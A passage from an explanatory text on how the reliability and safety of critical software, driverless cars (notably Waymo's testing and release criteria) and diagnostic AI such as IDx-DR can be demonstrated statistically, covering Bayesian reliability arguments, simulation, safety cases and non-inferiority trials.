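In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid the impossibly long test for aircraft software. They used a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than aviation's usual 10⁻⁹ per hour. Software that exactly met this target would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

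One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would reach the target. But the remaining bugs cause failures more and more rarely, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

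Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in real software. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can also try to run the tests faster than real time, which helps with equipment that seldom has to act. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years to test instead of a million. The same method makes it feasible to test a reactor protection system. A flight-control computer, however, may process ten inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as running it in real time.

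A tempting way to shorten testing is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. For a program that runs once a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and engineers would only have to test each version enough to establish its one-in-a-million rate.

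The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, which is as hard to prove as the original target. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably miss the difference, as Butler and Finelli note. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

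Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can establish a failure rate that low for aircraft software. This doesn't mean the software is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion, but in 2011 they rejected the idea that software has a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, below which nobody can prove a failure rate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing is feasible.

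### The chance of surviving as long again

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian inference to calculate how likely the machine is to fail next month, which the plant owner cannot learn from a confidence bound. The method starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (together, the "prior") and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives.

Suppose an observer knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. The system then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. High rates become less plausible, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by now. Averaging over the rates that remain gives the chance of surviving another *t* hours:

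*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, an observer needs to have seen 19,000 hours without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, since no one builds a reactor protection system without taking great care. So they also work out how confident an observer would need to be before testing. Suppose the system is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and testing has covered only 1,000. In one of their examples, an observer who ends up convinced that the system meets this requirement must have given it a 45.8% chance of running that long before the test, which raised the figure by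 about four percentage points.

A strong prior belief can be reasonable, but it needs evidence of its own. A developer might say that its last ten products all met their reliability targets. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. That leaves an 8% chance of missing a target that may be one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that somebody verified that the ten earlier products met their targets, which is usually impossible for very low failure rates.

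### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor may have good reason to believe that a car is probably very safe, but no basis for saying how likely each rate is. Using a mathematically convenient curve to supply these probabilities adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the answer when the record contains few or no failures.

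Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Many priors are compatible with such limited beliefs, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply it to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before road testing, that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The calculation is as follows:

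1. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly a hundredth of the human rate, the highest rate that the belief allows.
2. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. Such a car is not good enough, but it is as hard as possible to expose by driving.
3. The odds that the car is good enough are therefore 9 to 1 at the start. For 95% confidence, they must reach 19 to 1, so they have to grow by a factor of 2.1.
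4. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of *e*^(*dn*), where *d* is the difference between the two rates. A factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the RAND distance. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the same calculation requires 476 million miles, nearly twice the RAND distance.

The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence comes from the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simple safety systems, separate from the car's machine learning, that stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Someone who doubts that a new car is probably 100 times safer than human drivers has no reason to accept the shorter distance. This disagreement is easy to see because the method states the belief as a single number.

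The assessor also cannot use this belief to support a death rate lower than a hundredth of the human one, however far the car travels. For claims close to that limit, the method requires more miles than the RAND calculation does.

Whether a prior is conservative depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for estimating how likely software is to handle its next *m* demands without failing, which differs from the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate. An assessor who reuses a prior that was conservative for one question to answer another may therefore be too optimistic without knowing it.

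### When the record leaves something out

Many operating logs record that a failure happened but not what kind it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how this omission affects a claim about a safety monitor, a program that either lets a car carry out its planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

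Whether the log records the type of each failure makes no difference until the monitor first fails, but it can then matter a great deal. Suppose the assessor can defend a minimum for the monitor's total failure rate, but not for the rate of each type of failure. A good monitor might then never intervene needlessly, and all its failures might be missed dangers. If the log shows one needless intervention, then under the worst prior this proves that the monitor is not a good one, and no later record can restore the assessor's confidence. If the log says only "one failure", the assessor would regain confidence after a limited number of further successes, and so would make a more optimistic claim from the less detailed log.

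Few people would give up on a monitor after one false alarm, so the extreme result is mainly a reason to argue for a realistic minimum for each type of failure. With such minimums, an assessor who knows the type of failure can also regain confidence in a limited time. It is still worth recording the type, because nobody can reliably add it years later.

Even a detailed log can be wrong about which decisions were failures, so a record that lists none may still contain some that nobody recognised. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, it may have prevented one or braked unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, but the result depends on the model they use.

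### Conditions that the formula takes for granted

The formula applies only if the test resembles the machine's real work, if failures occur independently, and if the machine stays the same.

**Representative conditions.** The plant's 3,000 alarms may include only six that warn of a chlorine leak. If the machine handles all six correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for chlorine alarms is about 40%, by the exact formula for small samples. The total of 3,000 is therefore weak evidence about the alarms that matter most. Similarly, Waymo's 271.3 million miles provide hardly any evidence about driving in snow, because its cities have no appreciable snowfall.

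Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from results in another.

A single fault in a plant can set off 100 alarms within minutes. These alarms aren't independent tests, because the machine will probably get all 100 right if it diagnoses the fault correctly and may get them all wrong if it doesn't. A record of 3,000 alarms from 30 such episodes without a failure is therefore closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% per episode instead of 0.1% per alarm.

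*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to allow for doubt about whether test outcomes are independent. It shows that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, a growing record without failures can eventually reduce it. This is because a long run of successes may mean that the software is reliable, or that its failures come in clusters and it hasn't reached one yet. In some cases, a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one, because failures that are isolated are evidence against clustering.

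Strigini accepts that these assumptions are usually wrong but argues that the calculation is still useful. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even when every mile counts fully, it cannot support the claim under realistic conditions. But a company that passes the calculation still has to show that its miles were relevant.

### What a software update does to the record

Strictly speaking, an updated machine is a new machine with no record. Even a repair can make it worse, because a programmer who removes one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to be sure of a fix. They report that for some large systems, a new fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

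If the mileage count restarted after every software update, an assessor could prove little about the safety of a modern driverless car. Suppose a release covers 40 million miles without a death before the next one replaces it. The 95% upper bound on its death rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. Ten releases with the same record would give a bound of 0.75 if the assessor could treat them as one machine.

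Waymo combines the miles from all its releases in its public comparison with human drivers. It argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too little statistical power, and that researchers also combine different manufacturers' cars when they measure the effect of automatic braking. This is a sound way to find out how much harm the fleet has prevented so far, but it is weaker evidence about the current release, because a dangerous new version would barely change an average over 271.3 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that these are separate questions and evaluates each new release before using it.

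An assessor can use part of the old version's record by arguing that the new version is probably no worse. If they are 95% confident that the old version's death rate was at most a hundredth of the human rate, and 90% confident that the update did not make it worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the same target, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%. Starting from 85%, the conservative method requires 112 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers. This approach keeps much of the old evidence, but how much depends on the strength of the argument about the update, which is easier to make for a corrected map than for a retrained driving model.

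Peter Bishop and colleagues have proposed "confidence bootstrapping", which, as Salako and Muhammad describe it, uses earlier safe operation to decide how far to expand a fleet. A company starts by running a few cars for a short period, keeping both the fleet and the period small enough that a cautious calculation gives a high chance of no failure. If no failure occurs, the new evidence justifies a larger fleet or a longer period, and the process repeats. Few people are exposed to the risk early on, when little is known about how safe the cars are.

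How well this staged approach works depends on what the company can justify believing at the start. Suppose a fleet has driven one million miles without a death, and the assessor began knowing almost nothing about its safety. If the chance of a death in each stage is limited to 5%, the first new stage can add only about 53,000 miles. Later stages can be longer, and after about 110 of them the fleet would reach 275 million miles. But the chance of getting that far without a death is only 1 in 275, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula. If the assessor can instead justify 90% confidence that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, the chance of covering the same 275 million miles without a death is at least 87%. If the cars are in fact very dangerous, a death will probably reveal it while the fleet is still small.

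## Evidence gathered before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a driverless car long before it has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to show how often it causes deaths. The developer can gather evidence from staged emergencies, reconstructed crashes, simulated traffic and near misses. None of these directly measures harm, so the developer also needs a reason to believe that good results predict fewer deaths and injuries on the road. Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce road testing and conclude that none can fully replace it.

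### Emergencies that other people cause

Waymo's collision avoidance testing, which compares its software with a model of an attentive driver, is useful only if the test scenarios resemble the emergencies the cars will encounter.

Waymo first built its list of scenarios by combining types of road user, road layouts and manoeuvres, leaving out combinations that could not lead to a conflict. Kusano and colleagues describe how engineers then adapted the list from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

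Test drivers act out many of the scenarios on a closed track while a car's sensors record them, using mannequins in place of people where the danger is too great. Engineers can then alter the recorded speeds and positions to make a collision more likely, and they run each new software version through the altered scenarios in simulation. For scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generate the sensor data by computer.

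The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Scenarios that are very easy or where a collision is unavoidable contribute little, because the software and the model driver will have the same result. To check that a group of scenarios separates good driving from bad, the engineers vary the model driver's reaction time. If the model driver's collision rate hardly changes, they add more scenarios to the group.

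Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user, and into two larger groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In each group, the software must have no more collisions and no more "serious injury events" than the model driver. A statistical model estimates the chance of a serious injury from details of the impact, such as its speed. Waymo counts a collision as a serious injury event if that chance is at least 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for anyone else outside a car. The model driver reacts faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, so the standard there is stricter.

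Waymo's software met both requirements. To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track and required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the real car had. The track tests can use only soft targets such as mannequins, so they don't check simulated crashes between vehicles.

Waymo also checked the list against 419 events from supervised road testing. In each event, a test driver had taken over, and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have collided. The list did not cover 106 of the events (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the result suggests that even a careful list omits many scenarios that only driving on real roads will reveal.

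The test does not estimate the risk of a second collision after the car avoids the first. For example, if the car stops for a pedestrian and the driver behind hits it, the test does not count that crash. This omission may be important because many of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

A developer can reconstruct real emergencies instead of inventing them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They kept 72 after excluding crashes with missing records, crashes on roads that Waymo's software could not yet handle, and crashes in which it could not take anyone's place, such as one involving only a motorcycle.

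The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, either the "initiator" (the road user whose unexpected move started the conflict) or the "responder" (the one who had to react). Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) gives the example of a driver who speeds through a red light into the path of a car with a green one. In the initiator's place, the software kept to the speed limit and stopped at the light. In the responder's place, it slowed down and let the speeding car pass.

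| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. In the four milder ones, another vehicle turned left across its path. The estimated chance of a serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in one of these and from 11% to 0.7% in another. The software avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without hard braking or steering.

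The machine's perfect score in the initiator role is weaker evidence than it seems, because these crashes began with human mistakes such as running a red light or drifting out of a lane. A machine that obeys traffic signals and stays in its lane will not repeat them. It may make mistakes that people don't, but a collection of human crashes contains no examples of those. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

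The responder results are more informative, because the other driver still makes the same mistake. But the reconstructions rely on police reports, mostly leave out surrounding traffic and assume average sensor performance. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result, which allows for randomness in the software but not for errors in the reconstruction. If a car was going 5 mph faster than the reconstruction assumed, or a van blocked the view, a near miss in the simulation could have been a crash on the road.

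The original responders are also an easy baseline to beat, since all of them ended up in a fatal crash. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the attentive-driver model through 16 of the Chandler conflicts. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84%. The software therefore left less than half as much injury risk as the model did. A difference of two collisions out of 16 is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in every case, which is stronger evidence. Waymo had completed a version of this study by 2022, so the results are weak evidence of how its current software performs.

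### Simulating rare events

Neither of these methods produces a crash rate. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the missing step, in which an assessor multiplies each scenario's frequency by the chance of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adds up the results. A simulation of ordinary traffic does much of this automatically if events happen in it as often as they do on real roads, but serious crashes are then just as rare. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains that an event with probability *p* per run takes about 1/*p* runs to appear once.

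Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for the change. The tester draws each situation *x* from an altered distribution *q* instead of the real one, *p*, and weights each crash by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and that the software crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true rate is one crash per million miles, so a direct simulation would need about 50 million miles to produce 50 crashes. With importance sampling, the calculation is as follows:

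1. The tester makes a car cut in during half of all simulated miles.
2. In 10,000 miles, there are about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes.
3. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002.
4. The weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 10,000 miles gives one crash per million miles.

The test is 5,000 times shorter, but it works well only if the tester has made the right events more frequent. Suppose the software also has an unsuspected fault that causes one crash per million miles without any cut-in, so its true rate is two per million. The test includes only 5,000 miles without a cut-in, so 99.5% of the time it will miss this fault and give half the true rate. The other 0.5% of the time, the unexpected crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but a developer may run only one.

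Betschinske and colleagues consider choosing *q* the main difficulty, especially when many variables describe a situation. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driverless cars, already use related methods and report the same problem.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system from the University of Michigan. The system learns normal traffic from recorded driving and adds hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing against the lights, with probabilities based on crash data. A learning algorithm then adjusts how often the hazards occur, which the researchers say makes estimating a crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

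They tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs that took 936 hours. The estimate was 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles. They put the human rate at one every 540,000 miles, which makes the software about 2,000 times worse. (Their human figure is close to the American rate of police-reported crashes. If they should have counted crashed vehicles instead, the ratio is nearer 1,300.)

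The simulation gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out every crash that would come from failing to detect something. The crash rate is also high enough to measure easily without importance sampling, since 50 crashes would take only 12,000 miles. The result is good evidence that this planner was far from ready in that simulated traffic, but not that the method is accurate for software that crashes as rarely as people do.

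Any error in the simulated traffic carries over to the estimate. If cars really cut in five times as often as the simulation assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be five times too low. Running the simulation more times will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct the error. An event that the simulation never generates is left out of the estimate, however deadly it is.

Simulation errors can also make a machine look worse than it is. Existing simulations often leave out people's emergency reactions and so produce unrealistically aggressive collisions, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026). TeraSim's designers match its overall accident rate to real statistics, which limits such errors but doesn't eliminate them. A simulation with too many cut-ins and too few careless pedestrians could still match the accident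 rate of human drivers, but it would make a machine that handles cut-ins well and pedestrians badly look safer than it is.

A simulation can still reveal a fault when its events occur more or less often than they do on real roads. In one TeraSim run, a car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which stopped completely and then pulled away so slowly that the driver behind hit it. Engineers can fix this behavior without knowing how often it would happen.

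### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a developer can measure the rate of near misses sooner. Multiplying that rate by the share of near misses that turn into serious crashes gives the rate of serious crashes.

Betschinske and colleagues describe this kind of calculation for automatic emergency braking. Engineers count how often the system wrongly predicts a collision, and separately estimate how often such a prediction makes the car brake needlessly. If they are 97.5% confident in an upper bound for each figure, they can be at least 95% confident in the product of the two bounds. However, the second figure may have to come from an older system, and there is no established way to adjust it for a new one.

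Another method, extreme value analysis, estimates the collision rate by extrapolating from how close the near misses were. Suppose a car comes within 0.6 seconds of a collision 1,000 times per million miles, within 0.4 seconds 100 times and within 0.2 seconds ten times. If the pattern continues to zero seconds, the car will collide once per million miles. Betschinske and colleagues rate the threats to this method's validity from slight to serious.

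Extrapolating from near misses to severe crashes fails when the two have different causes. If a car's software does not recognise a person lying in the road, the car may hit them at full speed without any earlier near miss of that kind. Training the software to keep larger gaps could halve the number of near misses without fixing this fault.

Extrapolating from near misses also fails when the share that turns into severe harm differs between people and machines. Waymo's later record can be used to test this, with minor injuries in place of near misses. Waymo's human benchmarks imply one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. Extrapolation would have overestimated the serious crashes in this case, and it would underestimate severe harm from a machine that fails rarely but badly.

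### Safety cases and Waymo's release criteria

A developer still has to explain why all this evidence justifies a release. The usual format is a safety case, which the American standard UL 4600 defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for Waymo's safety case.

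A claim might be that the alarm watcher in the chemical plant misses at most one chlorine alarm in 1,000. The evidence might be that it caught all 3,000 simulated chlorine alarms. The argument has to include reasons why the simulated alarms are similar enough to real ones. If those reasons are wrong, the claim may be false even though the evidence is accurate.

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that the company uses to review a release:

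| Criterion | What Waymo reviews | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards and verified the safeguards | Process |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be | Judgement |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test | Process |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver | Scores |
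| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles against a human benchmark | Rates |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Rates |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Scores and rates |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Judgement, informed by rates and scores |
| 9. High severity | Coverage of and performance in scenarios that could cause grave injuries | Judgement, informed by test results |
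| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug, given the worst harm it could plausibly cause | Process |
| 11. Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time | Process |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring of cars already in service | Process |

Criteria 4 to 7 are the most clearly numerical. The process criteria can also involve numbers, such as the share of hazard analyses completed, but these measure how much work the staff have done rather than how well the car drives. The fifth criterion is closest to a crash rate. It combines real collisions with simulated ones, based on events from testing and earlier service.

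Outsiders can judge from Waymo's account of its criteria whether it reviews the right things, but not how good the results have to be, because the account leaves out the targets. Waymo says that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. For collision avoidance testing, Waymo says only in its 2025 criteria that the minimum passing score varies between groups, so outsiders can't tell whether a group may now pass with a worse result than the model's.

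Each criterion has an owner, an expert who recommends targets and reports on whether the release meets them. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins and makes the final decision. It can approve a release with conditions, such as a maximum mileage, a limited set of cities or a gradual rollout.

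No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically overrides the others. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have still blocked an entire deployment and restricted one already under way, but they don't describe the events. Leaving the decision to judgement lets the board act on a warning that no metric captures, but also approve a release that misses a target.

### Arguing toward a wanted conclusion

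The main objection to safety cases is that the developer, who wants to release the product, also writes the argument for releasing it. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern, citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the accident, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

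One reply is to have independent people assess the safety case. At Waymo, the team that writes the case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some errors, but they all work for the company. Under the UN method that Op den Camp and de Gelder describe, the manufacturer gives its safety case to a public authority, which decides whether to approve the vehicle and can check test results itself. The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Outside review isn't always enough either. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case approved it without checking it properly.

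Another reply is that data from the road will show when a developer's predictions are wrong. Waymo monitors each new release to see whether it performs as predicted. If a developer predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, it should see about five in ten million miles. Ten or more would happen only 3% of the time if the prediction were right, so that many crashes would give the developer good reason to doubt the methods behind the prediction. Outsiders can make the same check only if the developer publishes its prediction in advance.

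The Chandler study's simulations can be roughly checked against later road data. In the simulations, Waymo's software in the responding role avoided 17 of 21 crashes at intersections but none of the three in which another vehicle hit it from behind. On the road, Waymo has since had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than its human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The simulations therefore correctly indicated where the software would help most, although they covered fatal crashes and the road data cover all injuries.

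## Missed cases, false alarms and clinical trials

A machine that reads medical scans, like the software that looks for mines in drone photographs, can miss what is there or raise a false alarm, and a single failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people in a screening programme have a certain disease. A machine that calls everyone healthy is wrong only 1% of the time, a rate few doctors could match, but it misses everyone who has the disease.

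Researchers report both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with the disease whom the reader, human or machine, correctly flags. Specificity is the percentage of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. A machine that classifies everyone as healthy has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

### Fewer misses but more false alarms

Suppose a doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, while a machine scores 90% on both. The machine misses half as many cases but raises twice as many false alarms. Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

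| Setting | Missed cases, doctor | Missed cases, machine | False alarms, doctor | False alarms, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic, 20% ill | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Screening programme, 1% ill | 2 | 1 | about 50 | 99 |

In the clinic, the machine raises two extra false alarms for each extra case it finds. In the screening programme, it raises about 50.

The choice also depends on how bad each error is. Say a missed case does as much harm as ten false alarms. The machine is then better for the clinic and the doctor is better for the screening programme. In general, the machine is the better choice if

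*p* × (gain in sensitivity) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (loss of specificity) × (cost of a false alarm),

where *p* is the prevalence. With these figures, the machine becomes the better choice once more than about 4.8% of patients are ill.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that false alarms in breast screening cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary, invasive and costly procedures. If a false alarm only makes a radiologist look at an image again, it takes a few minutes, and 50 of them may be worth accepting to find one more cancer.

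Many machines score each scan, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a scan counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off finds more cases but causes more false alarms. The machine in the example might therefore match the doctor's specificity if its cut-off were raised, and a fair comparison should include how many cases it would still find at that cut-off.

### Test sets with too many sick patients

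Researchers often compare AI with radiologists on a specially prepared set of scans. According to UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit*, a set of 240 mammograms probably includes 100 with cancer, whereas real screening finds about five cancers per 1,000. The extra cancers are necessary because 240 ordinary mammograms would contain only about one. But if a machine has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, about 87% of its alarms will be correct on the test set and only about 4% in real screening.

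The radiologists also know that the set contains many cancers, so they may read it differently from their usual work.

American regulators have relied on such studies before. According to UW Medicine, an older technology, computer-aided detection, won FDA approval and public insurance payments after early studies suggested it helped radiologists. Later research invalidated those results, yet more than 92% of American imaging facilities were still using it a decade afterwards, in 2016. A machine can be hard to remove once clinics have bought it, which is a reason to test it in ordinary clinics first.

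### How a non-inferiority trial works

A trial needs a rule for deciding whether the machine may replace the doctor. Requiring proof that the machine is better may be too strict if it is cheaper or can work where there are no doctors. But finding "no significant difference" proves little, because a small trial can easily overlook a large difference. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the machine is at most slightly worse:

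1. Before the trial, the researchers fix the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they will accept. Say it is five percentage points of sensitivity.
2. They measure the difference between the machine's sensitivity and the doctors', and calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data.
3. The machine passes only if the whole interval is better than five points worse.

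Suppose the doctors find 80% of cases among 1,000 patients with the disease, and the machine finds 79% among another 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4.5 points worse for the machine to 2.5 points better, so the machine passes. With only 500 patients in each group, the same percentages give an interval from 6 points worse to 4 points better, and the machine fails. Its developer therefore can't help it pass by running a small trial.

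The developer may be able to get a less sensitive machine through a trial with a generous margin. If the margin is ten points and each group has 1,000 patients, a machine with a true sensitivity of 75% will pass about three-quarters of the time, although it misses 50 more of every 1,000 cases than the doctors do. Doubling the size of the trial raises the machine's chance of passing to 97%, because more data make it clearer that the machine is less than ten points worse.

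The losses can also add up. If the regulator compares the next machine with this one instead of with the doctors, and each new machine is five points worse than the last, three approvals would lower sensitivity from 80% to 65%.

Fixing the margin beforehand stops researchers from choosing one to suit the result, but it doesn't make the margin reasonable. A loss of five points in sensitivity may be acceptable for a machine that screens people who would otherwise get no examination. It is much harder to defend if patients already see a good doctor and the machine only saves money. Specificity also needs a limit, because otherwise a machine could pass by flagging everyone.

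### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether the damage is more than mild. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 test of the program on patients with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics.

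Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin determined who had the disease.

The trial did not have doctors examine the same patients. Instead, the researchers set minimum values in advance, and the lower end of each confidence interval had to exceed them. They also set higher targets, which they discussed with the FDA:

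| Measure | Minimum | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR passed on both measures. Its measured sensitivity also exceeded the 85% target, but the confidence interval extends below that, so the trial showed only that the true sensitivity was very likely above 75%. The program missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease, but only one of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight.

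These figures leave out 33 patients whose photographs the program rejected as too poor in quality, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic sent those ten home, the sensitivity would effectively be 83%. If it referred all 33 to an eye doctor, it would miss none of the ten but refer 23 people unnecessarily.

An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference images and partly to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff.

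IDx paid for the trial, which creates a risk of bias. But an outside contractor locked the software so that the company could not alter it during the trial, and withheld the results until the data were final.

The minimum sensitivity of 75% was higher than that of ophthalmologists in earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, who found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The comparison is rough because those studies involved other patients. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. If 500 of 1,000 people with the eye disease see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 365 get a diagnosis. If a clinic photographed all 1,000, a machine with a sensitivity of 75% would flag 750. Even if only half of those then went to an eye doctor, 375 would get a diagnosis, 10 more than without the machine.

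An eye doctor may notice other diseases too. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR, which was not designed to detect this sign, did not flag six of them. A clinic that replaces a full eye examination with this program therefore loses some protection that the trial's sensitivity figure doesn't measure.

### Results from later eye-screening systems

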